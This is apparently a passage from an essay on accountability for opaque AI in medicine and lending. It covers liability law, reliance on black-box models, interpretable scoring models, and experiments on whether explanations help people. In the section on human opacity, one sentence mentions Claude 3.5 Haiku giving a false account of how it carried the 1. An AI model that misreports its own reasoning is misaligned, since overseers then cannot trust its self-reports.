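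Kroll replied to this line of thought in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018). He argues that the people who build and run a system always decide that it is fit for some purpose, and that regulators should ask for the assumptions and tests behind that decision instead of an explanation of every output. In the X-ray case, people chose to train the network on images from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, chose an objective that rewarded any cue correlated with the diagnosis, and decided which tests were enough. Somebody at a third hospital decided to buy it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on the arrangements people make, and that they can agree in advance that a company answers for a machine even when it behaves unpredictably.

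At least one tribunal has held a company responsible for what its chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his journey. When he sued, the airline denied liability for the chatbot's statement. The tribunal in British Columbia ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and awarded him compensation.

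Matthias and Kroll disagree mainly about what a person must be able to foresee. If the developer had to foresee the token itself, Matthias is right that a gap exists. If the developer only had to foresee that a network may pick up some accidental feature of the hospitals that supplied its training data, there is no gap, because researchers have published many examples of this. The second standard seems fairer. The owner of a dangerous animal is often legally liable for its attacks, whether or not she could have predicted a particular one.

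Kroll's reply is less convincing about who should be held responsible when many people were involved. The hospitals that supplied the images, the developer, the buyer and the radiologist may each have acted reasonably given what the others had told them. Blame may also fall on whoever was closest to the patient. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The radiologist whom Article 14 puts in charge of oversight could easily become one, although she has the least influence over how the network works.

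### When nobody foresaw the feature

Suppose the X-ray network misses a patient's pneumonia because her image has no token, and she is seriously harmed. To win a negligence claim, she generally has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. She does not usually have to show that anyone foresaw exactly how it would happen. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still held their employer liable, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

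By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend itself just by showing that it had never thought of the token. A missed diagnosis is an obvious danger in a network that looks for pneumonia, and it has been publicly known since at least 2018 that such networks can do much worse at hospitals that did not supply their training data. A developer who never tested the network at another hospital would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. If it ran sensible tests that failed to reveal the fault, the patient's claim would probably fail and she would bear the loss.

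Strict liability avoids this result, because the patient does not have to prove that anybody was careless. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the patient must still show that the network was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its connection with the harm once she shows that it is likely. The network's opacity therefore partly helps her, because the developer then has to disprove the presumption.

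The directive does give developers a defence that could apply to unforeseen features, although member states may limit it. A developer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own knowledge does not matter. This defence should rarely succeed for a network like this one, because the defect can be discovered without identifying the feature. Zech and colleagues measured the drop in their pneumonia networks' performance in Indiana without identifying every cue behind it. The case would be harder if a fault were so rare that no practical amount of testing would reveal it.

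The loan applicant has fewer options. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the cost of a refused loan. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but abandoned it in 2025. She can claim compensation under the GDPR if the bank broke that law and this caused her damage. If the station branch mostly serves one ethnic group, she may also have a claim for indirect discrimination, which in the EU and Britain does not depend on whether the bank intended or knew about the effect. The bank would then have to justify its use of the branch. If the branch is a bad predictor but disadvantages no protected group, she may have no claim for the refusal itself, because banks are generally free to turn people down for poor reasons.

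## Whether to rely on a system that cannot be explained

Suppose the hospital has tested the X-ray network on its own patients, an auditor has found no fault and the developer has agreed to pay for any harm. The hospital must still decide whether to use a network whose workings nobody can explain. Some philosophers think a good record is enough reason to use it. Others would replace the network with a model that people can read. Many engineers would keep it and show doctors an explanation next to each score, hoping the doctors will notice when a score is wrong.

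### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure how it works. In both cases doctors relied on evidence that the drug helped.

Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that this was wrong. Researchers also expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group. Defenders of opaque systems conclude that careful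 testing matters more than a good account of the mechanism.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this idea into a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for this can come from comparing its outputs with known answers, testing whether they depend on some quirk of the model, reviewing its past successes and failures, and asking experts.

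Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations do not remove opacity. A heatmap comes from a second procedure, and a doctor needs some reason to believe that this procedure describes the network correctly. The worry is justified, since guided backpropagation produced the same maps after researchers had scrambled the network. But some explanations need no second procedure. For example, an engineer who paints out the metal token can see the score fall. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent about transparency. They write that their theory does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

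A doctor who believes a result still has to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would be trying to keep the baby safe. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between believing a result and acting on it. They find some of these arguments compelling but still see "reasons for fear". Páez similarly argues that people may distrust even an accurate system with a clear explanation. To trust it, they must decide to act on its output, and that decision depends on what they stand to lose and how much risk they will accept.

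### What a drug trial provides

The comparison with medicines works only if the evidence for the network is as good as the evidence for a drug, and in some respects it usually isn't.

A drug trial tests a fixed product, and every later tablet contains the same substance. Test results for a network can become a poor guide if the developer later retrains it or the hospital buys a new X-ray machine. A drug trial also specifies which patients can take part, and regulators approve the drug for a particular condition, whereas researchers often test networks on whatever images they have.

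Moreover, a drug acts on human bodies, which work in much the same way in New York and in Indiana. A network may depend on something local, such as a metal token, so a good record at one hospital is weaker evidence about the next. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge this problem. They note that the cancer-treatment system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. (Drug trials have a milder version of the problem, because patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials.)

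A good trial assigns patients to treatments at random and measures whether they get better, but many evaluations of networks measure only how often the output matches a doctor's label. A network could do well on that measure without helping any patients, for example if doctors ignored its scores.

A hospital could fill most of these gaps without explaining the network. It could insist on a fixed version, run a randomised trial and keep checking afterwards. Suppose the network clears 10,000 X-rays a year without a doctor reading them. If a radiologist then checks 500 of them at random and finds pneumonia in ten, the network is probably missing about 200 cases a year. This check would work whatever the cause of the misses, but it finds faults only after they have affected patients. It could also easily miss a rare fault, for the same reason that 3,000 successful tests could.

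### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using models that need no separate explanation. One example is a scoring list, in which a person adds up a few points and looks up the risk. The following list, which an algorithm called RiskSLIM produced from data, predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested within three years.

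| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record has 0 points and a risk of 26.9 per cent. The list has the same form as the bank's single neuron, with a bias of −1 and weights of 1 or −1. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, which the logistic function converts to a percentage.

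Rudin describes the search for such readable models as minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size is the number of terms or rules. With λ at 0.01, the computer adds a term only if this reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is much harder than ordinary training, because it has to choose among an enormous number of separate combinations and cannot simply follow a slope.

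Rudin compares another readable model with COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis. The model has three rules that use only age, sex and the number of past offences, and it predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS did. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, nearly three quarters of the files will contain at least one mistake. This is a good argument against COMPAS, but it has little bearing on neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin points out, people could probably understand it if its owner published it.

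Her work on New York's electrical grid is more relevant. When her team predicted equipment failures from a fixed set of data, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance more by reading the models, finding faults in the data and correcting them. She concludes that for tables of meaningful facts, there is often no conflict between a model's accuracy and its readability.

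A 2025 comparison by Sven Kruschel and colleagues supports Rudin. They tested seven additive models, which use a separate curve for each fact where the bank's neuron uses a fixed weight. Compared with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, these models showed no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But opaque models for tables have also improved. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a transformer that by their account beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A hospital or bank would have to compare readable models with these newer systems as well as the ones Rudin had in mind.

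A less accurate model can still help people find faults if they can read it. Nautilus describes a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. Its neural networks were right more often than any other method. But a set of readable rules trained on the same data included a rule to send home patients with asthma, who are especially vulnerable. These patients had rarely developed complications because the hospital had always sent them to intensive care. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have read it in their weights.

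The rule was correct about patients who receive the usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who should receive that care. The example still supports Rudin's argument, because the doctors noticed the danger when they read the rule.

Images are harder, since a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed concept-bottleneck models, which first estimate properties that people have chosen and named, then calculate the result from those properties alone. For the X-ray, the last step might be

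score = −3 + 4 × (shadow on the lung) + 1 × (fluid around the lung)

If the network estimates 0.9 for a shadow and 0.2 for fluid, the score is 0.8 and the probability of pneumonia is 0.69. A radiologist who sees no shadow can change the 0.9 to 0, and the probability falls to 0.06.

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, such models graded arthritis in knee X-rays about as accurately as ordinary networks. On photographs of 200 bird species, they were two to seven percentage points less accurate, depending on how the researchers trained them. People also have to label the chosen properties in the training images, and an opaque neural network still performs the step from pixels to "shadow". That network could output "shadow" because of the token, but the radiologist could at least check the output against the X-ray.

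If a readable model misses two more cases of pneumonia in every hundred than a black box does, choosing it for its readability harms those patients. Rudin suggests that companies selling black boxes for important decisions should have to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. This seems a sensible minimum, because a hospital could then see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model. A less accurate model might still be better for patients if doctors used it better, but that depends on how people behave when they can see a model's workings.

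### Experiments on people who use the models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people predicted the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see its formula and others only its output, but the model gave everyone the same predictions.

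People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact version. On ordinary flats, following the model more closely would have improved the participants' estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, probably because the formula gave them too much to look at. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, a note that the flat was unusual almost removed the difference. People who could see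 the formula also did better in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before learning about the model.

Earlier studies had reported that explanations make people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI did better alone than with a person. In one study on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Even a bad explanation would have raised that last figure if it persuaded people to accept more of the AI's advice.

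Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88 per cent. Adding explanations made no significant difference in any of the three tasks.

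On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes. Highlighting phrases that one of the researchers had picked from the reviews by hand did no better than automatic highlighting, so better explanations did not solve the problem.

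Clinicians might be better at recognising a bad reason in their own field. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the participants were right 73 per cent of the time.

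| AI help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The researchers had biased some models on purpose. One rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps then highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but this did not restore the clinicians' accuracy. The gap of about two points between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit. A heatmap that marked a metal token might also be easier to question than one that marked bones.

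*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Another study compared three kinds of explanation on 118 people who were not clinicians. They preferred counterfactual explanations and trusted them more, but trust is an advantage only when the system is right.

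Some results favour explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, describes cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong at first, and seeing the explanation of the AI's mistake led the person to the correct answer. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice, so it could not test whether explanations make people accept wrong advice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions. That may be true of some explanations, but the experiments give little reason to assume that it is true of heatmaps.

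In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well they did together.

These results are consistent with the asthma case. The Pittsburgh doctors were examining a model before using it and had time to ask whether each rule made sense. Most participants in the experiments were working through one case after another and had other information to consider. Readable models and explanations therefore seem more useful to someone checking a model for faults than to a radiologist with many X-rays to read in a short time.

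### People are opaque too

Nobody can see how a radiologist's brain weighs evidence either, and her own account of a diagnosis may be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 looks less peculiar in comparison.

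John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. In Durán and Jongsma's summary, they deny both that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction, and underestimate statistical methods. If a network misses fewer cases than a radiologist, refusing to use it because it is opaque could harm patients.

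Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them. This comparison is weaker, because an engineer can explain the scanner to a doctor who asks, but nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network.

One reply to the double-standard argument is that human mistakes are more familiar. Hospitals know that radiologists miss faint shadows, especially when tired, so they can arrange shifts and second readings to suit. A neural network can change its diagnosis because somebody altered a few hundred pixels too slightly to notice, which a hospital would not expect of a radiologist.

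A network's mistakes are also more uniform than radiologists'. If two radiologists each miss 10 per cent of pneumonias and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same pneumonia only 1 per cent of the time. A network that misses 10 per cent would miss the same ones if it were run twice. The difference is smaller in practice, because some X-rays are hard for every radiologist. But if 200 hospitals buy the network, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong score again. Once somebody has found the fault, though, a single update can correct it in all 200 hospitals, which is much easier than retraining their radiologists.

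People can also answer questions. A radiologist can point to the shadow that worries her, and change her mind when a colleague mentions something that is not in the image, such as recent surgery. Rudin makes a similar point about judges, who can't easily combine a secret score with facts it leaves out. Nisbett and Wilson's experiment weakens this reply, because the radiologist may be wrong about what influenced her, but a colleague can still look at the shadow and judge whether it is a good reason for the diagnosis.

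A network is easier to test than a person in one respect. An engineer can run the same X-ray through it a thousand times, altering one detail each time, and record how the score changes. This would work less well with a radiologist, who would remember the X-ray from earlier rounds.
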